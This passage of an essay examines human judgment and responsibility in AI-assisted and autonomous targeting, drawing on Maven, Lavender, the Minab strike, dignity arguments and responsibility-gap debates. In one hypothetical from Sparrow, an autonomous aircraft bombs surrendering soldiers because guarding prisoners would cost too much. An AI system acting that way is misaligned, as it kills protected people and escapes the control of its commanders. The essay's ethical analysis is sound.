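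Davidovic thinks that approving an AI agent's choice of target usually falls short of her minimum standard for human judgment, which is that it should form part of the explanation of why an attack hit one target and not another. In her analogy, a police officer tells a prosecutor that someone resembling the suspect was near the scene of a murder and that the suspect owns the right type of gun, but leaves out a video that proves the suspect was elsewhere. The prosecutor charges the innocent suspect. Although the prosecutor signed the papers, the officer's choice of evidence is the main explanation for the mistake.

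Davidovic considers two other places where human judgment might enter. Developers exercise judgment when they build and test the agent, but it may revise its plans so often that their intentions no longer explain what it does. People could also supervise the agent while it works. She thinks it would process too much for anyone to follow, so the supervisors would need another AI system to watch it. They would then be judging whether the monitoring system was working properly rather than whether to attack the truck.

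The prosecutor analogy is persuasive, but it also applies to human filters, since the police officer is human. Commanders have always relied on analysts who decide what to show them. With human analysts, though, somebody's judgment explains the result, and a commander can ask them to check something further, just as the prosecutor could have asked whether the suspect had an alibi. Whether a commander can usefully question an AI agent this way depends on how engineers build it and how much time the commander has, so Davidovic's argument is strongest against agents whose work nobody can re-examine.

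Her argument also concerns a type of system more than a documented practice. She bases it mainly on Lattice, Anduril's battle-management software, and says there is no public evidence that Lattice runs on language-model agents. She does not expect governments to ban such agents. She would rather they stopped relying on human approval where it cannot work and put more effort into testing and into fixed limits that no language model interprets.

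### Better information, more time

In June 2026 the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said that a network of AI agents would give commanders "faster access to better information" and keep human judgment at the centre of every targeting decision, according to a Bloomberg story carried by NDTV.

Minab is a good argument for this view. People had almost seven years to act on the analyst's remark and did not. Updating a targeting database by hand is also slow. When relations with North Korea worsened in 2017, American intelligence staff needed more than a year to update the critical information on several thousand outdated targets. Software could compare every site on a list with public maps and send any mismatch to a person. Palantir has since added a feature to Maven that rechecks the underlying intelligence for anything that would disqualify a target. A person familiar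 with the work told Bloomberg that the feature had already caught some anomalies.

This kind of initiative adds to human judgment. A program can prompt staff to consider, for every target, whether there might be a school there. The staff before Minab failed to settle that question, and the program leaves the answer to a person. Agents are more worrying when they give commanders only a finished case for an attack. The same agent could do either, depending on what its users tell it to look for.

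When software prepares a target list in minutes, staff can spend the rest of the day studying the targets, but only if commanders give them that time. Before the attack on Iran, the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming opening assault, which the officials say left less time to finalise targets. Commanders seem to have used the faster software to attack more places sooner.

### Could the answer have been different?

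To help tell a decision from a formality, we can ask whether the person, with the information and time they had, could have reached a different answer and acted on it. This test is close to Davidovic's minimum standard, because if the person could only have said yes, their judgment cannot explain why the attack went ahead. It requires more than pressing a button, but doesn't require the person to repeat all the analysis.

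| Person | Information that could contradict the target | Time | Power to stop the strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons officer over Serbia, 1999 | A live picture of the church | Nine seconds | Yes |
| Lavender reviewer, as described to +972 | Little beyond the target's sex | About 20 seconds | Yes |
| Analyst who noticed changes at Minab, 2019 | Signs that the site had changed | Years before the strike | No |

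The weapons officer had less than half as long to decide as the Lavender reviewer but reached a different answer, because the picture showed what the missile was about to hit. More time would have helped the reviewer only if the army had also expected them to look at the intelligence behind the name. The reviewer would also have needed to know who else was in the building, because an attack on a real militant can still be disproportionate.

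In Minab, the analyst had reason for doubt but no way to stop a strike that came years later. The people who could have stopped it relied on a database that still listed the school as a military facility. If they had access to a recent satellite image and a few minutes to study it, they could have decided differently. If the deadline or the software made that check impractical, their approval was close to a formality.

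A reviewer can pass this test and still be careless, since it covers only what they could have done. How often reviewers refuse recommendations is some evidence of what they do. If reviewers approve thousands in a row, either the system is extraordinarily accurate or they have stopped deciding.

Even then, people elsewhere are making decisions. In the account given to +972, army commanders let officers adopt Lavender's lists after checking a sample, knowing that about one name in ten was wrong. That decision probably did more to determine who died than a reviewer could in 20 seconds.

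## Why should a human be the moral agent in a decision to kill?

If +972's sources are right, Israeli commanders knowingly accepted Lavender's error rate. We can ask them why, and blame them if they had no good reason. Blaming Lavender makes no sense, because it scored people without understanding what a high score would mean for them.

Objections based on machines' mistakes weaken as the machines improve. *Human judgment and lethal decision-making in war* (2018), a commentary from Scharre's think tank, CNAS, calls this a major problem for any ban based on current technology. Some philosophers and lawyers therefore argue that a person should make the decision to kill even if a machine would make it more accurately. Their arguments are about weapons that kill people, so they barely apply to a gun that shoots down rockets.

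### What a moral agent needs

A moral agent has to understand the reasons for and against an act, be free to act on them, and be able to answer for the choice. A five-year-old who fires a gun does not fully understand what death is. If guards force a prisoner to shoot another prisoner, the shooter understands what death is but is barely free to refuse. Answering for a choice means explaining it and accepting blame or punishment if it was wrong.

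A machine can follow rules without meeting any of these conditions. In *Robots and respect*, Sparrow (2016) argues that rules are not enough because ethics is "a realm of meanings". Killing someone on purpose is murder, unless it happens between combatants in a war, in self-defence, or when a state executes someone after a fair trial. A programmer could list these exceptions, but the machine would still have to recognise an intention or a fair trial. Even a perfect list would not convey why murder is a great evil. In Sparrow's view, people understand that through a network of moral and emotional responses.

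Sparrow expected computers to remain unable to apply such concepts for the foreseeable future. Language models can now discuss them at length and apply them to new cases, so his prediction looks too pessimistic. But a model can correctly call a killing murder without being able to be held morally responsible for one, and philosophers disagree about whether it understands what it says.

### The girl with the goats

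Before he worked at the Pentagon, Scharre led an Army Ranger reconnaissance team in Afghanistan. Stanford University's *In Drell Lecture, speaker calls for ethics and humanity* reports his account of a mission near the Pakistani border. His team saw a girl of about five or six circling their position with a herd of goats, and realised she was reporting their location to the Taliban by radio. Scharre thinks the law of war would have let them shoot her as an enemy combatant, but this was not an option for his team because it would have been wrong. He believes a robot programmed to comply with the law would have fired.

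The law of war permits attacks on combatants but does not require every attack it permits, so a robot that held its fire would also have obeyed the law. It would have shot the girl only if its makers had programmed it to attack every lawful target, and they could instead have programmed it never to shoot small children.

The case still shows that an act can be legal and wrong, so a machine that follows only the law could kill someone it shouldn't. Scharre asked how anyone would write rules for such cases ahead of time. A rule about children is easy to think of after hearing about the girl, but the next scout might be a farmer who carries the radio because fighters are holding his son. Scharre's team did not need a rule, because they understood what it would mean to shoot a small child.

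Their restraint also put them at risk, because the girl was telling the Taliban where they were. A commander who cared only about the team's safety might have preferred the robot.

### A mistake in Khowst

In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) argues for human judgment from his own combat experience. In August 2009 his Ranger platoon was 20 hours into a firefight in the mountains of Khowst, in eastern Afghanistan. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, and both his snipers and his machine-gun team reported enemy movement. Ramos authorised them to fire. They fired at the wrong place, and two Rangers were wounded, one of whom nearly lost his eyesight. Ramos immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his.

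He accepts that an AI system comparing the sensor feeds might have changed the outcome. But in close ground combat, he wants machines to inform the decision but never make it. A child crouching by a road could be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb, and soldiers work out which from behaviour and context. He writes that software only compares pixels with statistical patterns and that "AI computes; it does not judge." He allows that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is less to confuse them.

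This story is a surprising argument for human judgment, because Ramos's judgment failed and he thinks a machine might have helped. It is also weak evidence that AI can never interpret such a scene, since no AI took part. Engineers can test whether a machine can tell a child who is playing from one who is planting a bomb.

The story is better evidence for keeping someone who can answer for the decision. Better sensors might have prevented the mistake. But while a machine can record that it gave an order, it cannot admit fault as Ramos did when he called his commander.

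### The dignity argument

The best-known argument for a human decision-maker is about what we owe the person who dies. In outline, it runs:

1. Every person has a worth that others must respect, even when they may lawfully kill that person.
2. Respecting someone's worth requires a human being to consider them as a person before deciding to kill them.
3. When an autonomous weapon selects a person to kill, no human being has considered that person.
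4. So killing people with autonomous weapons violates their dignity.

Christof Heyns, a former UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, wrote that a machine "without morality or mortality" cannot do justice to the gravity of the decision to kill, even if it is more accurate than people. He thought a human being should make that decision afresh each time. The philosopher Peter Asaro also appeals to dignity and concludes that states must prohibit weapons that kill without a human decision.

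Sparrow explains the second premise using the philosopher Thomas Nagel's argument that, even in war, whatever we intentionally do to a person must be aimed at him as a person. On this view, soldiers who ask whether someone is a combatant or a civilian treat that person as a human being who may have a right not to be attacked. This creates a relationship, however terrible, between the killer and the killed. Sparrow argues that this relationship is missing when a machine selects the target, because in a sense nobody has decided whether the person should live or die.

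Burri (2018), in *What Is the Moral Problem with Killer Robots?*, denies that a targeting decision is morally flawed just because a machine made it. She argues that a robot attacking according to its algorithms is not being disrespectful, just as a lion hunting its prey is not being inconsiderate. She is right that a machine cannot insult anyone. But if a man releases a lion into a crowd, the victims have a complaint against him. The comparison leaves open whether an officer who sends out an autonomous weapon shows disrespect for the people it kills.

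Sparrow acknowledges that existing weapons pose a difficulty for his argument. An officer who fires a cruise missile at coordinates 1,000 kilometres away probably does not know who is there, and a landmine kills whoever steps on it. If people who use these weapons can have the right relationship with their victims, so can an officer who sends out a robot. Sparrow adds that the comparison might instead make us more uneasy about mines.

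Sparrow therefore relies partly on a weaker claim. What counts as respect, like what counts as an insult, depends to some extent on convention, and many people find the idea of killing by robot deeply disrespectful. Sparrow thinks this is enough to support a ban. But conventions change, and if people came to see autonomous weapons as no stranger than cruise missiles, this version of the argument would lose most of its force.

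### Dignity or lives?

The roboticist Ronald Arkin argues that future machines could follow the law of war better than soldiers. As Sparrow summarises his case, robots could take greater risks to confirm a target, since losing a robot matters less than losing a soldier. They would also have better sensors and feel no fear or anger. If so, requiring a human to make the decision would lead to more civilian deaths, and respect for dignity would be of little benefit to those killed.

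Sparrow replies that when innocent lives are at stake, the proper standard may be perfection rather than what soldiers usually achieve. A soldier who wrongly kills two civilians for every ten combatants cannot excuse himself by saying that others kill three. That is true of the soldier's excuse, but a government choosing which force to send faces a different decision. If each force would kill 1,000 combatants, the more careful one would kill 200 civilians and the other 300, so sending the more careful one would save 100 lives.

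Even Heyns acknowledged that if machines could comply with the law better than people, there might be an obligation to use them. Some defenders of autonomous weapons also appeal to what civilians want. Brian Williams has argued that people in Pakistan's tribal areas preferred drone strikes to the Pakistani army's much more destructive operations. Sparrow answers that choosing the less dangerous of two threats is not real consent. He is right, but the preference is still some evidence of which threat does less harm.

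*Human dignity and autonomous robotics*, a 2024 article, suggests that precise weapons that kill at once might make deaths in war less degrading. Someone bleeding to death from a badly aimed shot may care less about whether a machine or a person aimed it.

### Killing without reasons

The philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser start from the killer's motives. Imagine a soldier who enlists because he wants to kill people of a certain race, but who attacks only lawful targets. Or imagine a sociopath who follows every rule but to whom moral reasons mean nothing. Most of us would object to an army that deliberately recruited such soldiers, even if they made no mistakes. The argument is roughly:

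1. Other things being equal, it is wrong to let something that cannot act for moral reasons decide whom to kill.
2. An autonomous weapon decides whom to kill, but cannot act for moral reasons.
3. So, other things being equal, it is wrong to use autonomous weapons to kill people.

Heller replies in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* that such a weapon carries out a rule and decides nothing itself. The rule might be to fire when a camera image matches a database with more than 95 per cent probability. The people who chose the rule made the decision, so their reasons are the ones that count, just as a shooter's reasons count and a rifle's lack of reasons does not.

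This reply works well for a torpedo that hunts submarines, because the officer's reason for attacking one enemy submarine usually applies to the next. It works less well for weapons that target people. An officer may have a good reason to attack men with rifles in a certain valley, but that reason may not apply to a man who is about to throw his rifle away. The officer's reasons cover less of the decision to kill as that decision depends more on the weapon's own assessment of the people in front of it.

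The argument also has the odd consequence that it applies to a landmine that could recognise and spare civilians, but not to an ordinary one. Only the first would be choosing whom to kill, and it would do so without moral reasons. The three philosophers accept this, but they think other considerations can outweigh the objection. They write that cutting civilian deaths in a conflict from 10,000 to 1,000 might well justify using autonomous weapons.

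### Mercy and refusal

Soldiers can decide not to kill someone whom the law allows them to kill. The philosopher Alex Leveringhaus thinks that keeping this freedom at the moment of attack is essential to remaining human in war. MacIntosh, who defends autonomous weapons, compares that moment to the final phone call to a governor who can still stop an execution. If a machine carries out the strike alone, no person is there to reconsider it at that moment.

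Heller discusses a case from the Second World War that the philosopher Michael Walzer made famous. At Anzio, in Italy, British soldiers saw a German who was enjoying a fine spring day and had not noticed that he was exposed to their fire. They debated whether to kill him and decided to scare him away. Their sergeant objected that the man would now tell his friends where their trenches were. Heller sides with the sergeant, because the German might go on to kill others and because an army whose soldiers often spared the enemy would lose, even if it was defending its country against aggression.

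Mercy also doesn't help the people soldiers kill by mistake. Heller cites an estimate that misidentification caused 70 per cent of civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq. Dieter Birnbacher, whom Sharkey (2018) lists among the critics of the dignity argument, asks whether a terror bombing is less cruel just because the aircraft's commander could in principle be merciful.

Heller goes too far when he says that compassion is irrelevant to someone who drops bombs from 25,000 feet. The crew over Serbia were also some distance from the church, but they could see it, and Pietrucha thinks they would have spared it even with a radar beside it. A bomber crew with no picture of the target cannot do the same.

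A stronger argument is that soldiers can refuse criminal orders. A leader who wants to massacre a village needs soldiers who are willing to do it. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser argue that a machine without moral judgment cannot resist an immoral order as a soldier might. Heller answers that engineers could program weapons never to attack anyone they identify as a civilian. He adds that soldiers seem far more likely to obey criminal orders than to refuse them, citing the Early Warning Project, which listed 20 places where attackers were intentionally killing more than 1,000 civilians a year.

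Soldiers are an unreliable safeguard, but Heller's answer has two weaknesses. A software prohibition protects civilians only from people who cannot change the software, and a government that orders a massacre may well be able to. The record of massacres also leaves out those that leaders never ordered because they doubted that their troops would obey. Accurate weapons make this worry more serious because their owners could use the same accuracy to kill civilians.

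### Who is idealising whom?

Heller argues that critics who imagine an idealised soldier also idealise how soldiers kill. Many soldiers never see their victims. Infantry fire into areas where they suspect the enemy is hiding, and the crew of a B-52 bomber knows nothing about the individuals below. If killing is wrong unless someone first considers the victim as an individual, much of modern warfare is wrong even without robots. Heller makes the same point against those who think a killer must risk his own life.

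Schwarz and Renic (2025), in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, reply that no critic's argument depends on soldiers being good, and that few think killers must risk their own death. They argue that killing has a meaning only humans can understand. Soldiers who fire into a treeline may not know who is there, but they know what it is to kill a person. People also wrote the law of war for people, knowing that people are fallible.

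In their view, Heller is the one who idealises, because he compares flawed soldiers with machines that work as advertised. His evidence that machines can recognise uniforms includes a Chinese company's system that classifies photographs of consumer goods with 94.78 per cent accuracy. That system would misclassify about 52 in every 1,000 photographs, even without smoke, camouflage or an enemy trying to fool it. Another of his examples comes from a promotional video for a scanner that detects concealed weapons in places such as shopping malls.

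In his 2025 response, *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Heller concedes that companies exaggerate but says his argument does not depend on their claims. He would allow an autonomous weapon in a particular kind of combat only if it complied with the law at least as well as soldiers do there, and the state that wants to use it would have to prove this. He thinks machines may pass that test fairly soon in the air and at sea, but perhaps never in dense cities. If they never pass it, he promises to join the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. He responds to the complaint that AI makes unpredictable errors, while human errors are more familiar, by asking whether that matters to a dead civilian.

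Heller has the stronger argument on accuracy. His test is fair to both sides, and Schwarz and Renic's doubts about current technology are reasons to expect machines to fail it rather than reasons to reject it. But he also asks them to explain how human agency makes war less violent, as if their whole case were a prediction about violence. They object to machines that kill much as someone could object to a computer sentencing criminals, even if its sentences were as fair as a judge's. The weakness of their objection is that they do not say how many additional civilian deaths they would accept to avoid using such machines.

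In *Crimes of Dispassion*, a 2023 article, Renic and Schwarz expect highly systematised warfare to bring more violence, pointing out that systematic violence was a feature of colonial wars, ethnic cleansing and genocide. This history is a good reason not to assume that calm, orderly killing is humane. But people carried out all those atrocities, so we cannot tell from them whether machines would do worse.

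### If the machine had the better record

If years of testing and combat showed that an autonomous weapon harmed fewer civilians than soldiers did in the same conditions, some arguments for requiring a human moral agent would hold up better than others. The arguments also differ on where a human has to be involved.

| Argument | With a more accurate machine | Where it requires a human |
|---|---|---|
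| Machines misjudge close combat (Ramos) | Fails, at least in those conditions | Wherever people judge better |
| Dignity requires a fresh decision (Heyns) | Survives, but conflicts with saving lives | At each strike on a person |
| Killing requires a relationship with the victim (Sparrow) | Survives, but conflicts with saving lives | Possibly only where an officer sends out the weapon |
| Killing requires moral reasons (Purves, Jenkins and Strawser) | Survives, but saving lives can outweigh it | Where someone decides which people to attack |
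| A soldier can show mercy | Survives | At each strike, with a view of the target |
| Soldiers can refuse criminal orders | Survives, and may grow stronger | At enough points that a few people cannot act alone |
| Someone must answer for the killing | Survives | Somewhere in the chain |

The arguments from refusal and answerability are the strongest, because saving civilians in ordinary battles does not remove the need for either. The dignity and moral-reasons arguments still count, but they do not seem strong enough to justify thousands of avoidable deaths. They could reasonably decide the matter if the machine were only slightly more accurate than a human, or if its advantage were uncertain.

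Most of these arguments do not require a person to approve every strike. Deveraux (2026), in a US Army War College monograph, urges the Pentagon to define human judgment across the whole process of an attack, instead of focusing on what an operator can do after switching the weapon on. This approach would satisfy the arguments from answerability and moral reasons, provided that those who set the weapon's limits know enough about the people it will encounter. It would not satisfy Heyns, and it would leave no room for mercy towards a soldier who was about to surrender.

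Simply having a person approve each strike would not satisfy Heyns either. Schwarz and Renic cite a report that operators of Maven could approve as many as 80 targets in an hour. At that rate, they would have 45 seconds per target, which leaves little time to consider anyone as a human being.

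## Who answers for an unlawful attack by an autonomous system?

Even if a machine killed fewer civilians than soldiers do, someone would still have to answer for the people it killed. Singer uses a 2002 accident to show how hard it could be to determine who.

On the night of 17 April, an American F-16 pilot flying over Afghanistan at 23,000 feet saw flashes below and thought insurgents were shooting at him. He dropped a 500-pound bomb without permission. The flashes came from Canadian troops on a training exercise, and the bomb killed four of them and wounded eight.

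The Air Force charged the pilot, Major Harry Schmidt, with manslaughter and aggravated assault but later reduced the charges. A general then found him guilty of dereliction of duty, reprimanded him and took $5,672 of his pay. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Pilot reprimanded, fined in friendly fire incident*, the general concluded that Schmidt had "flagrantly disregarded a direct order". Schmidt said his superiors had never told him about the Canadian exercise, as CBS News' *Reprimand, Fine For Fighter Pilot* reported.

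If an autonomous aircraft had dropped the bomb, military lawyers would not have known whom to charge. Singer quotes a Navy officer who lists the candidates: the programmers who wrote the faulty target-identification software, the commander of the aircraft's squadron, the combatant commander who authorised its use, or all of them together. (A combatant commander runs American operations across a whole region.)

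The general could blame Schmidt for ignoring an order. An autonomous aircraft might have bombed the same flashes while following every instruction it had. But even with a human pilot, the blame may not have been Schmidt's alone. If he was right about the exercise, someone on the ground had also failed.

### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argues that learning machines can cause harm for which nobody is responsible. His examples are lifts, cancer diagnosis and robot pets rather than weapons. He holds that people are responsible only for what they control, and that control requires knowing the relevant facts and being free to act differently. With ordinary machines, the operating instructions determine who has control. If you burn down your house while using a candle normally, you are responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is.

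A machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory upsets this arrangement. Matthias imagines a Mars rover that remembers which kinds of ground were hard to cross and uses this to choose its route. The rover drives into a hole. The operator never told it to go there, and the programmer can say that the algorithm was sound and the rover acted on what it had learned on Mars.

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applies similar reasoning to war. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. It has not mistaken them for anyone else. Perhaps it calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge. Sparrow's argument runs roughly as follows:

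1. It is wrong to use a weapon in war if we typically cannot hold anyone responsible for the deaths it causes.
2. It is unfair to hold people responsible for what they do not control.
3. Neither the programmers nor the commander control what a sufficiently autonomous weapon chooses to do.
4. The weapon cannot be responsible, because nobody can punish it.
5. So it is wrong to use such weapons in war.

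Sparrow defends the first premise by arguing that we treat our enemies like vermin if nobody accepts responsibility for killing them, and that their families are entitled to know who killed them and why. Simpson and Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots’ Killings*, share his assumptions about just war but deny that responsibility is the crucial moral question.

### Programmer, machine or commander?

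Sparrow accepts that negligent programmers are responsible. But if the manufacturer has warned buyers that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong targets, he thinks responsibility passes to those who use it anyway. He compares blaming programmers for the choices of a learning weapon to blaming parents for what their grown-up children do.

That comparison is weak because engineers can stop a weapon from learning once they have tested it, whereas parents cannot decide whether their child will grow up to make independent choices. If engineers let the weapon go on learning in combat, they have chosen to make it less predictable. Stopping the learning removes the feature that Matthias's rover example depends on, though the weapon may still react unpredictably to a scene unlike any in its training data.

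Sparrow is more convincing about the machine. He argues that destroying or restricting it would be punishment only if it suffered in a way that moved us as a person's suffering does. We would have to care about sending a machine like that to die, and armies want robots largely so they can stop sending soldiers to die.

The commander is the hardest case. An officer who fires long-range artillery accepts the risk that a shell will land in the wrong place, and is answerable if one does. Sparrow thinks the autonomous weapons of 2007 were still like artillery in this respect, but would stop being so once they really chose their own targets. He compares such weapons to child soldiers, who make too many of their own decisions for their commanders to control them, but do not understand enough to be responsible themselves.

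But we blame adults who send children into battle, and international law makes it a war crime to use children under 15 in fighting. Sparrow could reply that we blame the adult for using the child, not for each person the child kills. Still, if child soldiers massacred a village, few people would accept the children's choice of victims as an excuse for the commander who sent them.

### What a prosecutor has to prove

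Someone can deserve moral blame without being guilty of a war crime, because a prosecutor generally has to prove intent or knowledge. Suppose a weapon mistakes a civilian vehicle for a military one once in every 10,000 encounters, and it destroys an ambulance. A gunner who deliberately fired at the same ambulance would have committed a war crime, but here there is probably none, because the commander who deployed the weapon neither wanted the ambulance destroyed nor knew it would be.

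A commander who knew that the weapon could not tell ambulances from army trucks and sent it to a road beside a hospital would be much easier to prosecute than one who never asked for the test results. National military law can cover some carelessness of this kind. American law, for example, punishes negligent dereliction of duty. But Singer's proposal to prosecute a programmer whose mistake destroys a village would usually need a legal basis other than the law of war crimes.

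Another route is command responsibility, the doctrine that makes superiors criminally liable for crimes their subordinates commit. Superiors are liable only if they had effective control over those subordinates, knew or had reason to know about the crime, and failed to prevent or punish it. Taken literally, the doctrine does not fit an autonomous weapon, because a weapon cannot commit a crime and so there is no offender to punish.

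In *Command Responsibility*, Miller (2021) nevertheless proposes the doctrine as a model for defining meaningful human control. In a version adapted to machines, a commander's responsibility could depend on whether they knew, or should have known, that a weapon was making unlawful attacks, and whether they withdrew it until engineers had fixed the fault. This test would matter most after the first such attack. If a weapon destroys an ambulance, it might be that nobody has committed a crime, but a commander who reads the report and sends the same weapon down the same road the next day cannot plead ignorance.

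Some people propose closing the remaining gap by making the state pay for all the harm its autonomous weapons do to civilians, whoever was at fault. This would help victims, who would not have to prove what anyone knew or intended. It would also give governments a financial reason to test their weapons. But taxpayers would bear the cost, and a reckless commander might face no penalty. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of Iranians killed on Flight 655, without accepting legal liability, and nobody stood trial for shooting it down.

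Unlike a payment, a criminal conviction is also a finding that a particular person did wrong. The Nuremberg tribunal, which tried Nazi leaders after the Second World War, held that international crimes are committed "by men, not by abstract entities", and that international law can be enforced only by punishing the individuals who commit them.

### How much does a commander control?

The gap argument depends on the claim that commanders do not control what autonomous weapons do. The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich rejects its conclusion, using a demanding definition of control. A person controls whether an outcome occurs if:

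1. there is an order they can give;
2. if they gave it, the outcome would occur in all relevantly similar situations; and
3. if they did not give it, the outcome would not occur in any of those situations.

A commander who orders a reliable weapon to bomb a certain building at a certain time meets all three conditions. The machine carries out the attack, but whether the building is bombed depends on the order.

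A Harpy that spends hours searching for radars is different. Suppose its commander wants to destroy an enemy radar without harming civilians. At launch the radar is on an empty hill, but four hours later the enemy has parked it beside a school. The order that would have led to a lawful strike on the hill now leads to one next to a school, so the second condition fails. If the commander has no link to the weapon, no new order can change this. The third condition can fail too. If another unit has sent its own Harpies into the area, one of them might destroy the radar even if this commander had launched nothing. Himmelreich avoids this by assuming that commanders' areas of control do not overlap.

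Himmelreich argues that a commander who sends a weapon to find its own targets controls whether anything in the area is at risk from it, though not which targets it attacks. He compares the commander to a killer who has two captives and uses a machine that kills one of them at random. The killer cannot control which captive dies but is plainly responsible for the death. Likewise, commanders can be responsible for the risk they took, even if they hoped for a different result.

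A person can be responsible in this sense without being to blame. If a mountain rescue leader sends a team to save an injured climber, and the climber and a rescuer both die, the leader has to explain the decision and may owe the families an apology, even if the decision was right.

Himmelreich's argument shows why the commander has to answer, but we can tell little about how much commanders are to blame from their control over such a broad outcome. An officer who launches a weapon over empty sea and one who launches it over a city both control whether it puts anything at risk. We judge them differently because of how great the risk was, what they knew about it and whether they had a good enough reason to take it.

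### Blame for the launch

Burri suggests that commanders should use autonomous weapons only where they can identify conditions sufficient to make the resulting harm morally permissible. For example, a weapon doesn't need to understand morality if it operates in a stretch of sea that contains only enemy warships. A commander who launches without securing such conditions is responsible for the deaths that follow. The Harpy's commander would have to limit the search to a period in which they had good reason to believe that no radar would move near civilians.

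This reverses the gap argument. If a weapon is too unpredictable for anyone to control, that is a reason to blame a commander who knows this and uses it. If the commander does not know because the weapon was not properly tested, the people responsible for testing it are at fault. That leaves cases in which everyone took reasonable care and nobody could have foreseen the result. Ordinary weapons also cause such accidents, and Sparrow accepts that nobody is responsible for some accidental deaths in war. He objects to weapons that typically cause such deaths.

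In *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, a 2026 chapter from a US defence institute, Filler similarly argues that AI leaves command responsibility intact, and that any accountability gap comes from deliberate or negligent choices by institutions. In his view, commanders who authorise a weapon to attack certain kinds of target within set limits remain responsible for those attacks. He argues that they should not delegate lethal action to a system unless they can explain when and why it is reliable. They may also have to answer for refusing to use AI where it could have reduced civilian harm.

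Filler models responsibility for autonomous systems on a captain's responsibility for her ship. If her crew's negligence causes a collision while she is asleep in her cabin, the US Navy removes her from command. A military can therefore hold someone answerable for a machine that person does not control from moment to moment. But the Navy can remove a captain without proving that she intended the collision or knew it would happen, whereas a war crimes court usually needs such proof.

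A more practical difficulty is that many people may each contribute a little to an unlawful attack. If officials' account of the Minab strike is correct, the analyst, the staff who kept the database and the planners who relied on Maven could each say that someone else should have stopped it. Filler proposes dividing responsibility in advance, so that developers answer for foreseeable design flaws, operators for how they judged the situation, and commanders for authorising the system's use. He also wants tamper-resistant logs, but warns that recording how a decision was made does not ensure that anyone answers for it.

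### The moral crumple zone

The responsibility gap is the danger that nobody answers for a wrongful attack. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes another danger, that the wrong person does. The front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. In a "moral crumple zone", according to EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers, the nearest human operator takes the blame for an automated system's failure, which protects the system's reputation.

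Sparrow described a related problem in 2007. A fighter pilot's computer turns radar data into icons marked friend or foe. The pilot makes the final decision, but bases it on information that someone else's machine has already interpreted, possibly wrongly.

Keeping a human in the loop can therefore seem to close the responsibility gap when it only creates a crumple zone. For example, it would be unfair to put most of the blame for shooting down the British Tornado on the Patriot crew. They had seconds to question a system that the Army had trained them to trust, whereas the Army's commanders had far longer to change the training.

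Filler worries that senior leaders will say they lacked the knowledge or control to prevent an attack, which shifts blame to operators. He also describes AI as a possible "moral car wash" that lets leaders feel a machine has authorised the violence they ordered. The two problems reinforce each other, because a leader who can point to an operator's approval has less reason to ask whether the operator could have refused.

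Operators are not always scapegoats, though. Schmidt may have lacked information about the Canadians, but he could have kept them safe by obeying the order he was given.

### Feeling responsible for what the machine did

Operators may blame themselves even when nobody else does. Moral injury is lasting harm to a person's conscience from doing, witnessing or failing to prevent something that violates their moral beliefs. It often involves guilt and shame, while post-traumatic stress disorder involves more fear and flashbacks. Some writers expect autonomous weapons to reduce moral injury, because soldiers will do less of the killing.

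Alexander (2025) doubts this in *Conscientious Centaurs*. He notes that American bomb-disposal teams in Iraq and Afghanistan named their robots, held something like funerals for some that were destroyed, and on rare occasions risked their lives to protect them. Soldiers who see a robot as a teammate or an extension of themselves may feel they share in what it does.

He also borrows an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams. A truck driver, through no fault of his own, hits and kills a child who runs into the road. Nobody should condemn the driver, but we would find it strange if he felt no worse than a bystander did. Someone who launches an autonomous weapon that then kills a child might also feel worse than a bystander would, even if an inquiry clears them of all blame. An operator who has lost the power to intervene could feel worse still, because they may have to watch an attack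 they believe is wrong.

Nobody has yet studied soldiers who operate such weapons, so the closest evidence comes from drone crews. One study that Alexander cites found no significant difference in mental health diagnoses between drone pilots and pilots of crewed aircraft, while others found more psychiatric symptoms among drone crews. This suggests that physical distance does not protect people from the psychological effects of killing. But drone crews usually fire the missile themselves, so we cannot learn from these studies whether people feel less guilt when a machine makes the choice.

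Filler sees some value in this distress because it reminds people that killing is serious and may restrain them. That is a good reason not to design weapons that make killing feel like routine office work, but it does little to justify leaving the burden on operators who could not have prevented an attack. Their guilt would not make the next attack less likely, though a commander's guilt might.

### When is blame fair?

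We can fairly blame someone for a wrongful attack only if they had a reasonable chance to prevent it or make it less likely. To have that chance, they needed enough information, time and authority to choose differently. An approval needs the same conditions to be a real decision.

The information people need before they can be held responsible for an attack depends on their job. Operators need some evidence besides the machine's own recommendation, such as a live picture of the target. Commanders need to know how the weapon performed in conditions like those it will face, who lives in the area and how quickly the situation there could change. Programmers need to know where the military plans to use their software. People who lack this information can still be at fault for not seeking it, as when a commander could have asked for the test results but didn't.

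Someone also chooses the time limits. If a proper check takes five minutes, a reviewer can do 12 in an hour. A superior who demands 80 an hour should answer for the mistakes that proper checks would have caught.

An operator has little real authority to refuse an attack if they expect to be punished for a reasonable refusal. Someone who refuses in good faith and turns out to be wrong should not lose their career. When people lack the information, time or authority to do their job, responsibility moves to whoever could have provided them. If an enemy missile leaves only ten seconds to respond, responsibility moves to the people who decided beforehand what the system could do in that time.

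These conditions partly answer the Navy officer's question. Suppose an autonomous aircraft had bombed the Canadians because its software mistook their gunfire for an attack. The programmers would be to blame if they had carelessly missed this flaw or hidden it. The squadron commander would be to blame if he knew about the exercise, or could easily have found out, and had the power to keep the aircraft away. The combatant commander would be to blame for approving flights without making sure that crews and software had up-to-date information about friendly troops. More than one could be at fault, and one person's guilt would not excuse the others. If all had done their jobs well, it would be unfair to punish anyone, but the United States would still owe the families an explanation and compensation.

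## Can legal and ethical norms be built into the weapon itself?

Courts and inquiries judge an attack after people have died. If engineers could program the law of war into a weapon, it might refuse to carry out an unlawful attack in the first place. In 2009 Singer sketched a checklist that a robot could run before it fired:

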